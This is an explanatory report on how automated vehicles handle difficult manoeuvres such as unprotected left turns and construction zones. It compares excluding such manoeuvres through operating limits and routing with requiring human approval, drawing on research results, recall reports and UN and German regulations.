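Data from ordinary driving or simulation could not replace recordings of the real site, though simulated data helped detectors that had also been trained on those recordings. The high scores in the last row should be read with some caution because the training and test clips came from the same 6–7 km construction corridor. The dataset also groups the work-zone equipment into one category, "barrier", so a detector can score well without distinguishing a cone from a concrete wall. The night scores exclude pedestrians because the night recordings contain only two.

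### Inferring the path

Even a perfect list of objects would not show which path the two rows of cones mark. Researchers therefore also train models to predict the path, usually by comparing each prediction with the path a human driver took through the same site.

In Ghosh and colleagues' version, the model receives an image and the first part of the driver's path, then predicts the rest of the path and its end point. Seen from the camera, 54% of the predicted end points were within half a degree of the real ones, and about 7% were more than 5° out. At a distance of 50 m, a sideways error of 5° is over 4 m, which is wider than a lane. Some of the model's failures are relevant to the cone example. It sometimes picked the vehicle in front as its destination, regardless of the rest of the scene. At junctions it could not represent all the possible routes, and in heavily blocked work zones it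 failed altogether.

A newer approach uses vision-language models, which take in images and text and can explain a scene in words. When Liao and colleagues tested several on ROADWork in 2025, the models failed to produce a correct path in 68% of cases. A path counted as wrong if it strayed more than a set number of pixels from the one the human took, even if it would have been safe. The researchers' system stores past failures with code that corrects them, and retrieves that code for similar scenes. It cut the average error to about a third.

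Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WorkDrive*, argue that these models detect the cones but base their plans on features familiar from ordinary driving, such as traffic lights. They counted how often a predicted path ran into an obstacle in the image. General-purpose models from late 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, did so in 17% to 22% of cases without special training. The researchers then trained a much smaller model in stages:

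- After training on recorded paths alone, it hit an obstacle in 14.7% of cases.
- Adding written explanations of each driving decision reduced this to 12.3%.
- Having the model name a steering action before it drew the path reduced it to 11.5%.
- Rewarding the model only when the action and the path agreed reduced it to 7.0%.

Before that last stage, the action and the path disagreed about a fifth of the time. The model might decide to steer left and then draw a path straight ahead. Making the path follow the decision brought the biggest improvement. Including detailed information about the cones and signs in the explanations mattered less, lowering the final collision rate from 7.8% to 7.0%, which is still about 140 of the 2,032 test frames. The failure that Jiang and colleagues describe may be real, but their results suggest that turning a sound decision into a path is at least as much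 of a problem.

Xie and colleagues tested two planners that also used LiDAR. By day, 5% to 6% of the paths the planners produced led to a collision within two seconds. The collision rate averaged over this and shorter periods was about 2%, and adding simulated work zones to the training data cut it to between 1.1% and 1.8%. These tests replay recordings, so the plan doesn't affect what happens next, and the vehicle cannot, for example, take a wrong turn and then recover. *WZPlanner* (2026) includes a test in which the vehicle can do this, with 76 simulated work zones, each in three kinds of weather. The paper's own model predicts the edges of the lanes and the work zone together with several possible paths, which suits a scene that can be interpreted in two ways.

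These are all research models, and a commercial system with more sensors and its own training data may do much better. But the scores help explain why developers also want information from outside the vehicle.

### Closure feeds and shared maps

The Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx) is a US specification that lets road agencies publish closures in a common format, so developers do not need separate software for every state and city. An entry can give a work zone's location, its start and end times, the lanes it closes, and whether the agency has verified these details or only estimated them. For the vehicle approaching the two rows of cones, an accurate entry showing the right lane closed would make the gap the likely route.

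The entry is hard to keep accurate because a crew may start late or finish early, and many work zones move along the road as the crew completes each stretch. The Federal Highway Administration's *Effects of Work Zone Infrastructure on Transitioning From Automated to Manual Driving* (2024) notes this problem and predicts that an ADS will need other ways to confirm that a work zone is there. One is a radio transmitter at the site. A cheaper one is a barcode on the warning sign that drivers can't see, which a test vehicle could read from 312 ft (95 m) in daylight. Pennsylvania's transport department, PennDOT (2022), planned a demonstration to measure how much improvements in connectivity, visibility and mapping would each help an automated vehicle through a work zone.

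An operator with many vehicles can also update its own map. The first car to encounter a new closure reports it, and the operator sends the change to the rest of the fleet. But that first car still has to interpret the cones by itself, and if it misreads them, the update may spread the error to other cars unless somebody checks it. Reopenings are also hard to detect, because cars that avoid a closed road can't observe that the crew has left.

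### Handing over to a driver

A vehicle with a driver can avoid interpreting the work zone by handing over control in time. The Federal Highway Administration tested how advance messages affect this handover, using a car with Level 2 driver assistance on a closed runway. Each of 88 drivers approached a lane closure twice at about 50 mph with the assistance on. A tablet near the dashboard displayed a message on only one approach.

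The message either warned only that a work zone was ahead or also gave the distance and which way to merge. It appeared 312 ft or 1,640 ft (500 m) before the first warning sign. The shorter distance represented what a vehicle could learn by reading signs, and the longer one represented a radio message.

Drivers switched off the assistance an average of 1,230 ft before the closure when they received a message, compared with 803 ft when they didn't. At their speed, this gave them about 17 seconds of manual driving before the closure instead of 11. They also changed lanes 440 ft earlier. Heart rate and skin conductance, the study's measures of stress, did not differ significantly.

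Drivers who received the fuller message at the longer distance took over earliest, 1,380 ft before the closure. Those who received the bare warning at that distance took over later than any other group with a message, perhaps because they saw no reason to act until they knew what the road ahead required. This explanation is tentative because each group had only 21 to 23 drivers. Drivers also looked at the fuller messages for longer, about 1.5 seconds in total, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 seconds for the bare ones.

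The conditions were favourable because the messages were always correct, a researcher sat in the car, and the drivers knew they should take over in a work zone. But to make drivers rely on the messages, the researchers left out the arrow board, which drivers can often see from more than a mile away.

These drivers were also supposed to be watching the road already, whereas a Level 3 driver may be reading or watching a film. The agency cites one simulator experiment in which every driver put down a phone and took over within ten seconds. In another, where nothing on the road prompted the request, the slowest driver took 25 seconds despite having nothing else to do. In the runway test, the later messages appeared about 25 seconds before the lane closed.

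## First view: exclude the manoeuvre through the operating limits

A developer who takes the first view keeps the vehicle away from a difficult turn, merge or construction zone until tests show it can handle it. Operating limits mostly describe roads, weather and traffic, so the developer has to work out what they mean for each manoeuvre. To do this, the developer lists the conditions and the behaviours each road demands, tests them in combination, and marks each combination as allowed, allowed on approval or excluded.

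### From conditions to manoeuvres

For the conditions, a developer can use ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), an international standard better known by its number, ISO 34503. It divides an operational design domain (ODD) into three categories:

- Scenery elements stay in one place. They include road types, junctions, lane markings and signs.
- Environmental conditions include weather, lighting, airborne particles and, less obviously, the vehicle's data connection.
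- Dynamic elements are other road users and the vehicle itself.

At the junction in the opening scene, the lanes and lights are scenery and the delivery van is a dynamic element. Construction falls mostly under scenery, which has entries for temporary lane markings, temporary road structures and mobile work zones.

The developer can include a condition in the ODD, exclude it or make it depend on another. In one of ISO's examples, an ADS may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. A developer who includes a broad category also includes everything below it. Rainfall, for example, includes cloudbursts, so a system that can handle only light rain (under 2.5 mm an hour) needs a narrower entry. Similarly, if the developer includes a zone, such as the area inside a boundary on a map, the ODD covers everything in it that isn't explicitly excluded. An ODD that covers "the city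 centre" therefore covers every construction zone there unless the developer excludes them.

*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) distinguishes permissive definitions, which include everything except what the developer rules out, from restrictive ones, which include only what the developer lists. Restrictive definitions suit the first view better because they exclude anything the developer forgets to consider, such as flooded underpasses.

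A list of conditions covers where and when a vehicle may drive, but not what it must be able to do there. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026), by three engineers at the self-driving truck developer Torc Robotics, proposes a taxonomy of 21 behaviours to fill this gap. Eight are for highways, eight for urban roads and five for freight hubs, and they range from obeying the speed limit to lining up with a loading bay. A freeway trip requires merging and lane changes but no turns across oncoming traffic, whereas a suburban main road may require all three.

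Entering a construction zone is not one of the 21. Instead of ISO's three categories, Shinde and colleagues use the PEGASUS research project's six-layer list of conditions, one layer of which covers temporary changes to the road. Construction is therefore a setting in which the vehicle has to do ordinary things, such as keeping to its lane when the lane has moved. In principle, this makes construction zones the easiest of the three cases to exclude, because the developer can remove them from the conditions directly.

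### Why the left turn comes top

Shinde and colleagues give the unprotected left turn the highest safety load of all 21 behaviours. They divide safety into keeping a sufficient gap, avoiding collisions when something unexpected happens, and keeping the vehicle stable, and this turn requires all three at once. The vehicle must find a gap in the oncoming traffic, react to people in the crosswalk, and stay stable through the curve. It must also follow the signal, the right-of-way rules and the unwritten courtesies between drivers. Steering and speed both matter throughout, so an error in one can cause an error in the other.

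This ranking is a judgement about how much the turn demands and is not based on crash data. Shinde and colleagues describe the taxonomy as illustrative, and their summary table lists safety and compliance as the two main properties for the left turn, highway merging and general junction negotiation alike. Still, the reasoning is consistent with the difficulties of blocked views, uncertain drivers and occupied crosswalks.

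For each behaviour, the taxonomy also lists the conditions that must be met before the vehicle starts. For the left turn, the signal must permit it, the crosswalk must be clear, and the time until the oncoming car would reach the vehicle must exceed a minimum. That minimum rises "significantly" in low visibility. Rain and darkness make the oncoming car's distance and speed harder to measure, and a wet road lengthens braking. Shinde and colleagues give no figure for the turn, but in an illustrative example of a lane change in rain at night, they raise the minimum gap by 20%.

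The same example shows how a developer tests a behaviour and a set of conditions together. A vehicle on a three-lane highway must move into the centre lane to avoid an obstacle, while another car cuts into that lane 1.5 seconds from a collision. The vehicle passes the test if it keeps the enlarged gap, stays within a limit on sideways acceleration, and settles in the middle of the new lane within three seconds of finishing the change.

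Nobody can test every combination of conditions and behaviours. If each of the six layers had only four settings, there would be 4,096 sets of conditions, and 86,016 combinations with the 21 behaviours. Many make no sense, such as docking at a warehouse on a motorway, but the developer still has to choose which of the rest to test and infer how the system would perform in the others. ISO recommends testing inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it, including checking whether the system refuses to start where it should not drive.

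The developer marks the results, allowing manoeuvres that clearly pass and excluding those that clearly fail. "Allowed on approval" makes sense for a narrower group, where the vehicle fails in ways a person could correct, such as misreading a sign. It makes much less sense if the vehicle measures oncoming speeds too late, because a person looking at the same images will not measure them sooner.

Neither ISO's categories nor the taxonomy contains an "on approval" label. ISO leaves the role of a human driver or dispatcher out of the ODD but includes connectivity. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) also treats the connection as one part of the ODD. A vehicle that needs remote approval for a turn needs a working connection at that junction, so a turn that was allowed on approval becomes excluded as soon as the signal is lost.

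### One turn in three settings

The table applies these steps to a left turn across two oncoming lanes. The basic gap is the six seconds that American road designers allow a passenger car for this turn, and the rainy case adds the illustrative 20%. The 31 m viewing distance is how far the car can see past the delivery van before it creeps forward. The other two viewing distances are invented, because a developer would have to measure them for its own sensors.

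| Setting | Gap needed | Distance oncoming traffic covers in that time | Distance at which the vehicle can detect it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day, 25 mph street | 6.0 s | 67 m | 150 m | Allowed |
| Rain at night, 25 mph street | 7.2 s | 80 m | 90 m | Allowed on approval |
| Clear day, 45 mph road, view blocked by a van | 6.0 s | 121 m | 31 m | Excluded |

On the clear day, the automated vehicle has room for error. Even at 40 mph, an oncoming car travels 107 m in six seconds, which is well within the automated vehicle's sensing range.

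In the rain, the sensors' range leaves only 10 m to spare. A driver doing 35 mph would cover 113 m in 7.2 seconds, so the vehicle might accept a gap before that driver comes within range. A developer might ask for approval here so that someone can check for a pedestrian in dark clothes or standing water. But approval doesn't extend the sensors' range, so a stricter developer could reasonably exclude the turn.

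The case for excluding the turn is clearer when the car's view is blocked. *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (2020) analyses a similar turn, in which the car moves at 4.5 m/s (10 mph) and cannot see the through traffic. It assumes that the car obeys the law in most places and does not enter the junction merely to stop for a better look. Once this car has committed to the turn, even an evasive manoeuvre cannot keep it safe in the worst case, so the only reliable safeguard is the decision whether to start.

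But the van may drive off ten seconds later, and the turn then passes because 121 m is within the vehicle's daytime range. A developer setting limits in advance cannot know when a van will be there. It can exclude left turns from all 45 mph roads, which also rules out many safe ones, or exclude them only when something blocks the view, in which case the vehicle must detect the obstruction at the junction.

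### Banning a turn through the route

ISO keeps the operational design domain (ODD) separate from the vehicle's behaviour, so "45 mph roads" is an operating condition but "no unprotected left turns" is not. A developer could exclude every junction without a signal phase for left turns, but the vehicle could not then drive straight through them either. Banning only the turn requires a restriction in addition to the ODD.

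Operators usually apply such a ban in the software that plans the route. The software treats the map as a network of road segments joined at junctions, and the operator can delete the link between a road and the one to its left, so the vehicle never enters the turning lane. In a milder version, the operator adds a penalty to the turn, and the software avoids it unless the alternative is worse.

Li and Zardini (2026), in *Where Should Robotaxis Operate?*, explored what limiting left turns might cost a robotaxi company. They planned a fleet's routes through Manhattan using the city's taxi records for May 2024, which contain about 200,000 trips a day, and capped the fleet's total number of left turns. In their model, the cap works like a charge on every left turn, which rises until the fleet stays within the limit.

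When Li and Zardini capped left turns tightly, the fleet served far fewer passengers and lost much of its profit. As they loosened the cap, ridership and profit recovered and then levelled off. An operator can therefore give up its least useful left turns with little loss of passengers or profit, but it would lose many passengers and much of its profit by avoiding nearly all of them.

The study measured passengers and profit, but not crashes. It counted every left turn as unprotected because its map didn't show signal phases. This probably overstates the number of hard turns, since many Manhattan streets are one-way and a left turn from a one-way street crosses no oncoming traffic. A company with a map of signal phases could apply the charge only where it was needed.

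Companies already use routing this way, or say they do. Before Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin in 2025, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that if the company was not highly confident about a junction, the car would "just take a route around that intersection", Electrek reported. Waymo told customers in July 2026 that it may reroute cars "for reasons known ahead of time", such as heavy traffic, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

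An authority can also impose the restriction. California banned Waymo from driving on freeways by adding a condition to the company's deployment permit, Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. In Germany, the authority that approves a vehicle's operating area could in principle refuse a route because of one bad junction, though TÜV SÜD notes that some details of this approval remained unsettled in 2025.

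### What exclusion avoids

This view is attractive because engineers decide whether to allow a manoeuvre weeks or months in advance, with test results and time to disagree. If they exclude it, the vehicle does not have to predict whether an oncoming driver will yield, and a remote assistant does not have to judge the situation from a video feed before the gap closes.

Exclusion is also easy to check. An inspector can see from the vehicle's logs whether it ever made a banned turn. Judging whether it chose a sensible gap in each of 100,000 permitted turns is much harder, because most poor choices don't end in a crash.

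Careful human drivers do something similar when they avoid a junction they dislike. After a Waymo car hit a child near a school in 2026, Waymo pointed to how quickly the car had braked. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety expert, told Axios that a careful, competent driver would have slowed down amid the chaos of drop-off time or taken a different route. His reply summarises the first view well, that some hazards are best dealt with before the vehicle reaches them.

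A video from Phoenix shows the sort of turn that better routing might prevent. Motor1's *Arizona Woman Tries Waymo For The First Time* describes a driverless Waymo creeping into the near lane of a wide road and stopping, which forced several oncoming drivers to brake. The car then crossed the far lanes while its passengers screamed. Creeping forward can be a sound way to see past an obstruction, but here it left the car stopped in the path of traffic. If there was a junction with a protected left turn nearby, routing the car there would have avoided the unprotected turn.

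### Cruise's left turn

The best-documented case of a company banning these turns involves Cruise, a robotaxi developer backed by General Motors. On 3 June 2022, one of its driverless cars crashed during an unprotected left turn. According to NBC San Diego, California had approved Cruise's commercial robotaxi service the day before.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) gives Cruise's account of the crash, filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. As the Cruise car began to cross the junction, another car was coming towards it at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. Cruise's software predicted that this car would turn right, which would have taken it directly across the Cruise car's path and into the same street.

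The reflexive planner, a safety feature, braked hard to avoid a front-end collision, and the Cruise car stopped in the junction. But the other driver suddenly left the turning lane, drove straight ahead and struck the Cruise car's right rear side. Gizmodo reported two injuries.

The prediction was natural, since a car in a right-turn lane usually turns right. The police put most of the fault on the other driver for speeding in that lane. Cruise argued that its software had faced two risks and chosen the one less likely to end in a serious collision. The company also acknowledged that the software may not have predicted the other car's path correctly or reacted well enough when that path changed.

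At 40 mph, a car 50 m away arrives in 2.8 seconds. The reflexive planner had to choose in what remained of that time, so no remote assistant could have chosen for it. Anyone approving the turn beforehand would have had to foresee that the speeding driver would change their mind and how the software would respond.

After the crash, Cruise disabled unprotected left turns across its fleet. It also reduced its ODD to a smaller area, a measure it listed separately. The two restrictions show the difference between banning a manoeuvre and narrowing the conditions in which cars may operate. Cars could still drive through junctions in the smaller area, but they could not make unprotected left turns.

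On 6 July, Cruise released new software with better predictions, then gradually reintroduced the turns. It determined that a car running this software would have taken a different path and avoided the crash. The recall, which covered the systems of 80 vehicles, came at the end of August, after all the repairs had been made. Cruise said in its original filing, published as NHTSA's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), that the regulator had suggested a recall notice as the proper way to inform the public. Euronews (2022) reported that NHTSA had also opened a special investigation of the crash.

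The case supports exclusion as an emergency measure. Cruise could turn off a manoeuvre before its engineers had corrected the fault, and the service kept running in the meantime. It is less encouraging about exclusion as a way of preventing the first crash. A 25 mph limit would put this turn among the easier ones in most developers' tables, and what made it dangerous was a driver doing something that no list of road conditions would predict. (Whether the type of manoeuvre is a good guide to risk at all is a wider question.)

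Deciding when to lift a ban is also difficult. Cruise reported one crash of this kind in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. With a single event, the true rate could plausibly be from one in 22,000 to one in five million, and that range excludes other kinds of left-turn crash. A company needs about 300,000 turns without a crash to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000. A fleet of 80 cars, each making 20 of these turns a day, would take just over six months to complete them.

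A company cannot accumulate those driverless turns while it bans them. It has to rely on simulation, test tracks and cars with a safety driver, then allow the manoeuvre again in stages and monitor the results. Replaying the June crash with new software, which is presumably how Cruise reached its conclusion, can show that the car would now handle that situation, but it gives little evidence of how often other unusual situations will occur.

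### Longer routes

The obvious objection to routing around left turns is that the other route has its own risks. Suppose a car is heading north through a grid of 100 m blocks and needs to go west at the next junction. To avoid turning left, it can drive straight on, turn right three times around the next block, and cross the original junction heading west. This adds 400 m and replaces one movement through a junction with five.

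If all five are equally risky, the detour is safer only if the left turn is more than five times as dangerous as each of them, even ignoring the extra distance. The left turn may well be that dangerous for the car behind the van on the 45 mph road. On a quiet street with a clear view, the detour could easily make the trip more dangerous, particularly because each right turn crosses a crosswalk that people may be using.

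A good route planner can often avoid this loop. If the destination is several blocks north and west, the car can turn left at any junction on the way without lengthening the trip, so it can choose one with a left-turn signal. The objection is strongest near the start and end of a journey, where there are fewer alternatives. A car leaving a side street may have to turn left because the road to the right leads away from the destination, and some addresses may be impossible to reach under the ban. The company then has to refuse the trip or make an exception, and the passenger losses that Li and Zardini report partly reflect how often that happens.

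Dense lane changes are harder to remove from a route than turns. A vehicle that finds no gap can stay in its lane and miss its exit, which takes longer but is usually safe. But it can't stay in its lane when an on-ramp ends or a crew closes the lane. An operator could avoid busy on-ramps at rush hour, but traffic can build up after the vehicle has set off.

### Roadworks on a permitted road

Construction zones are the hardest case for the first view, even though they are the easiest to exclude in writing. Junctions have fixed locations, but a crew can close a lane on any road the vehicle is allowed to use. The vehicle can stay out of the zone only if the operator knows about the closure beforehand or the vehicle recognises it on arrival.

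Advance notice of roadworks does not guarantee that automated vehicles will stay out of them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which Waymo's cars drove past ramp closures for planned works. Waymo restricted its freeway driving while it improved how the cars detected and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area.

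Curry (2026), in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, reported that Waymo later kept the affected cars off highways until it had updated their software. Excluding a whole road type is blunt, but it works for freeway construction because a car that never joins a freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane. The car can still encounter construction on every other street, and excluding those streets too would mean closing the service.

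ISO's answer is for the system to compare its surroundings with the ODD as it drives, and to predict an approaching boundary early enough to act. It can then slow down or otherwise limit what it does, ask any driver present to take over, or bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. But ISO 34503 sets no requirements for this monitoring, which still depends on the vehicle interpreting the cones correctly.

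A vehicle that recognises every closure can still be left with no permitted route. Hogan asks what happens if police divert a robotaxi onto a highway where it may not drive. The operator could have the car stop and block the diversion, or let it follow the officer's directions and drive outside its operating limits. The operator could also have the car refer the decision to a person, but it would then no longer be relying on exclusion.

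## Second view: a human should approve the manoeuvre first

On the second view, a robotaxi that police divert onto a highway it is not allowed to use would send a person its camera images and a proposed route, then wait for a yes or no. It would do the same at an ambiguous row of cones, or at a junction where it could not tell whether an oncoming driver was yielding. The company could accept trips it might have to refuse under an outright ban, and the vehicle would not start a risky manoeuvre on its own judgement.

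Human approval is attractive if people and vehicles make different mistakes. Someone looking at a construction zone may realise at once that a lorry has knocked over two cones, even though the vehicle measures the cones' positions far more accurately. But the person's time costs money and the vehicle may hold up traffic while it waits, so approval is worth having only for some manoeuvres.

### When to ask

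Four quantities determine whether the vehicle should ask:

- pv is the probability of a wrong decision if the vehicle decides alone.
- ph is the probability of a wrong decision if a person has to approve it.
- L is the average harm from a wrong decision.
- c is the cost of asking, which is mostly delay.

If the vehicle decides alone, the average loss is pv × L. If it asks, the average loss is ph × L, plus c. Asking is therefore better when

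(pv − ph) · L > c

The left-hand side is the harm that approval prevents on average. Suppose a driverless taxi has stopped before a gap between two rows of cones and plans to drive through. The table compares this manoeuvre with an unprotected left turn on a quiet street with a clear view. All the figures are assumed, and in both cases the person catches three-quarters of the vehicle's errors.

| Assumed figures | Gap in the cones | Left turn, clear view |
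|---|---|---|
| pv, vehicle alone | 2% | 1 in 100,000 |
| ph, with approval | 0.5% | 1 in 400,000 |
| L, harm from an error | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Harm prevented per request | $300 | $1.50 |
| c, cost of asking | $3 | $3 |
| Should it ask? | Yes | No |

A wrong turn does ten times as much harm in this example, but the vehicle is right so often that asking for approval costs more than it saves. A rule requiring approval for every unprotected left turn would cover many turns like this one. The case for asking is much stronger when the vehicle has a specific reason for doubt.

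Human approval can prevent errors even if the person is no better a judge than the vehicle. The taxi enters the gap only if the vehicle plans the move and the person approves it, so a mistake gets through only if both make it. If their mistakes are unrelated and 2% of the vehicle's plans are bad, a person who misses a quarter of the bad plans cuts the error rate to 0.5%.

In practice, the vehicle and the person will make some mistakes for the same reason. Suppose half of the vehicle's errors come from something its cameras cannot see, such as a trench behind a parked digger. The person sees the same images and misses all of these errors, so ph rises to 1.25%. Approval then prevents $150 of harm per request, half as much as before but still far more than it costs.

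Asking can also make the decision worse, as when the Waymo car in Austin passed the school bus after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. When the human is more likely to be wrong than the vehicle (ph > pv), asking is a mistake even if it has no other drawback.

The cost c includes the time of the passenger, the remote agent and the drivers behind, as well as the cost of good manoeuvres that the person refuses. If the person refuses one good plan in 20, and each refusal costs $40 in rerouting, that adds an average of $2 to each request to approve a good plan. The cost depends heavily on where the vehicle is waiting. A taxi at the kerb can wait a minute at little cost, but a car that needs approval to turn through a gap in oncoming traffic will usually lose the gap while it waits.

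The rule compares asking with deciding alone, but the operator may also be able to avoid the manoeuvre. Even with approval, the average loss at the cones is $103, of which $100 comes from errors the person misses and $3 from asking. If the taxi can turn round and take a detour that costs $10, it should do that instead. Approval is most useful when the vehicle has no cheap alternative, perhaps because it is already between the barriers.

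Outsiders cannot confidently apply the rule to a real service, because the seven companies that answered Senator Markey would not disclose how often their remote staff step in, let alone how often those staff correct a mistake.

### The driver in the car

Approval is easiest to obtain when the person is already in the driving seat. UN regulations on driver assistance first covered manoeuvres that the driver commands, then added ones that the system proposes and the driver confirms. The newest version also lets the system start a manoeuvre without confirmation, on any type of road.

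The lane-change distance formula comes from Regulation 79, which covers lane changes that the driver starts with the indicator. The driver therefore approves the manoeuvre by signalling.

The newer rules are in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), published by the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, which took effect on 22 September 2024. It allows functions that Regulation 79 does not. Regulation 79 has detailed requirements for each function, while Regulation 171 has more general ones, which authorities check through audits, tests and monitoring of cars already on the road. The regulation provides for three ways to start a manoeuvre:

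- In a driver-initiated manoeuvre, the driver commands it without any prompt from the system.
- In a driver-confirmed manoeuvre, the system proposes it and the driver agrees.
- In a system-initiated manoeuvre, the system gives the driver enough notice to react, then starts.

A driver-confirmed manoeuvre is manoeuvre approval in the strict sense, because the system must not start it unless the driver confirms. The system must have a justifiable reason for proposing the manoeuvre, show at least a visual signal, and give the driver enough time to respond. It must not propose a manoeuvre if it detects that this would force other road users to brake or swerve unreasonably.

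Even after the driver confirms, the system must check that the path is clear, the reason for the manoeuvre still exists, and the target lane is within its limits. It must also wait while it is warning the driver to pay attention.

One confirmation may cover more than the driver expects. The regulation lets a manufacturer treat several manoeuvres as one if they follow one another closely and have a single goal. Its example is a lane change combined with driving through a junction. A driver who agrees to move into the turning lane could therefore also be agreeing to the turn.

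The confirmation can be a very small action. In BMW Group's version, the car suggests lane changes at motorway interchanges and exits, and the driver confirms by glancing in the wing mirror. This takes almost no time and makes the driver look in the right place. However, drivers also look in the mirror to decide whether to change lanes, so a car that treats the glance as approval may start the manoeuvre before they have decided.

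Regulation 171 makes an exception to its confirmation requirement when the driver stops responding altogether. The system must then bring the car to a safe stop. If the car has a feature for driver-confirmed lane changes, it must also be able to move by itself into a slower lane or the emergency lane on a motorway. Stopping in a fast lane may be more dangerous than an unapproved lane change.

### Manoeuvres without confirmation

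The original Regulation 171 mentioned system-initiated manoeuvres but left the section for their requirements blank. A supplement removed the references to these manoeuvres to prevent misreading, and passed by 41 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A later revision, the 01 series, set out some requirements for them.

The 02 series goes considerably further. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) summarises the proposal as covering system-initiated manoeuvres away from motorways, and also when the system does not ask the driver to hold the wheel. The UN working party on automated vehicles endorsed the proposal in January 2026. The table below compares the arrangements.

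| Arrangement | Roads | Driver's hands | If an attentive driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 79, driver-initiated lane change | Divided roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists | On the wheel | No lane change |
| Regulation 171, driver-confirmed | Roads within the system's limits | Depends on the feature | No manoeuvre |
| 02 series, system-initiated | Motorways | May be off the wheel | The manoeuvre goes ahead |
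| 02 series, system-initiated | All roads, including city streets | On the wheel | The manoeuvre goes ahead |

The last row matters most for unprotected turns, since motorways have none. The regulation defines a manoeuvre as leaving the lane or the direction of travel, which includes turning at a junction. A car approved under the 02 series could therefore begin a left turn across city traffic without the driver's approval, as long as the driver was watching the road and holding the wheel.

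The committee of countries that apply UN vehicle regulations adopted the 02 series in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. Amendments like this become binding after a six-month period for objections. For example, the UN notified countries of an amendment to a noise regulation on 11 July 2025, and it took effect on 11 January 2026 (United Nations, 2026). On that timetable, the 02 series should take effect around January 2027. The separate UN rules for automated driving systems, adopted at the same session, also take effect then, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

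Driver-confirmed systems will not disappear at that point. A late change to the text, which GlobalAutoRegs also lists, sets 1 September 2029 as a cut-off for accepting type approvals, presumably those granted under earlier versions. Manufacturers may also keep driver confirmation because customers prefer it.

Another change before the June vote extended one of the motorway provisions to "highway-like roads". A parallel proposal for the 01 series defines these as roads with at least two lanes, a physical barrier between directions, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h, and no junctions, pedestrian crossings or railway crossings on the level. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel there at up to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The system would first have to verify the type of road for at least 500 m or 30 seconds, and would have to ask drivers to put their hands back on the wheel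 at least seven seconds before that stretch ended. The working party sent this proposal to a vote in November 2026. Because the definition excludes junctions, the change affects lane changes but not unprotected turns.

### Objections to dropping the confirmation

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, opposed the 02 series. Its *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) argues that drivers pay less attention as a system gets better, because they have less to do. They then have to notice a rare error and correct it in a fraction of a second. The 02 series requires the system to check that the driver is looking ahead, but a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else.

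UNECE acknowledges in the introduction to the original regulation that drivers are likely to trust a better system more and supervise it less. It also says that driver monitoring is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement".

Frank Mütze, ETSC's automation specialist, objects that the car does more of the driving while "the human remains 100% legally responsible for every action". This objection is especially serious for system-initiated manoeuvres. A driver who confirms an overtaking manoeuvre has at least chosen it. Without confirmation, the driver is just as responsible for a manoeuvre the system chose, and can stop it only by noticing and stepping in.

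Norway's representative also had reservations, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*. The representative welcomed the stronger driver monitoring but said that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring driver assistance too close to an automated driving system (ADS). If the two feel the same to drivers, some will stop supervising when they still need to.

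China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. The chair of the task force that drafted the amendments replied that each version added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems in the previous one. The working party's chair said that all the party's regulations, including this one, should improve safety, and invited countries to send data.

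That reply explains why the amendments came so quickly, but does not answer China's question about whether the existing uses have proved safe. If they have, adding more is reasonable. The 02 series requires manufacturers to report safety-critical events to the authorities, which may provide better evidence, but only after the cars are on the road. ETSC wants an EU agency to investigate crashes involving these systems, and points out that the United States already has a central authority that collects such reports.

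The decision rule suggests that the burden of proof should fall on anyone who wants to drop the confirmation. When a driver is in the car, confirming takes only a button press or a glance, so preventing even a few errors would justify asking. Opponents need to show that the confirmation prevents almost no errors, perhaps because drivers confirm out of habit, or that the prompts themselves distract drivers. Both are plausible, but the replies at the January session contained no evidence for either.

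According to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), EU member states may vote on 15 December 2026 on whether to approve Tesla's supervised driving system, which the company used to call Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

### Germany's technical supervisor

When a vehicle has no driver on board, someone elsewhere has to approve the manoeuvre. Germany created such a role in law in July 2021, in sections 1d to 1l of its Road Traffic Act. The law allows driverless vehicles in approved operating areas if each has a technical supervisor, who must be a natural person and can switch off the automated driving or enable a manoeuvre from outside the vehicle. The vehicle's registered keeper has this job by default but can delegate it, according to the Library of Congress's *Germany*.

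Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, and the only way past is across a solid line. An automated vehicle that can continue only by breaking traffic law must put itself into a minimal risk condition. It can then propose an alternative manoeuvre, such as crossing the line and returning to its lane after the lorry. The supervisor looks at the situation and decides whether to release the manoeuvre.

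The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle all the time and is not a substitute driver, according to the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024). The ministry says the supervisor must be able to respond when the system signals a need to "release a driving manoeuvre or deactivate the autonomous driving function". The framework does not allow remote driving, so a supervisor who disagrees with the proposed manoeuvre cannot steer the vehicle instead.

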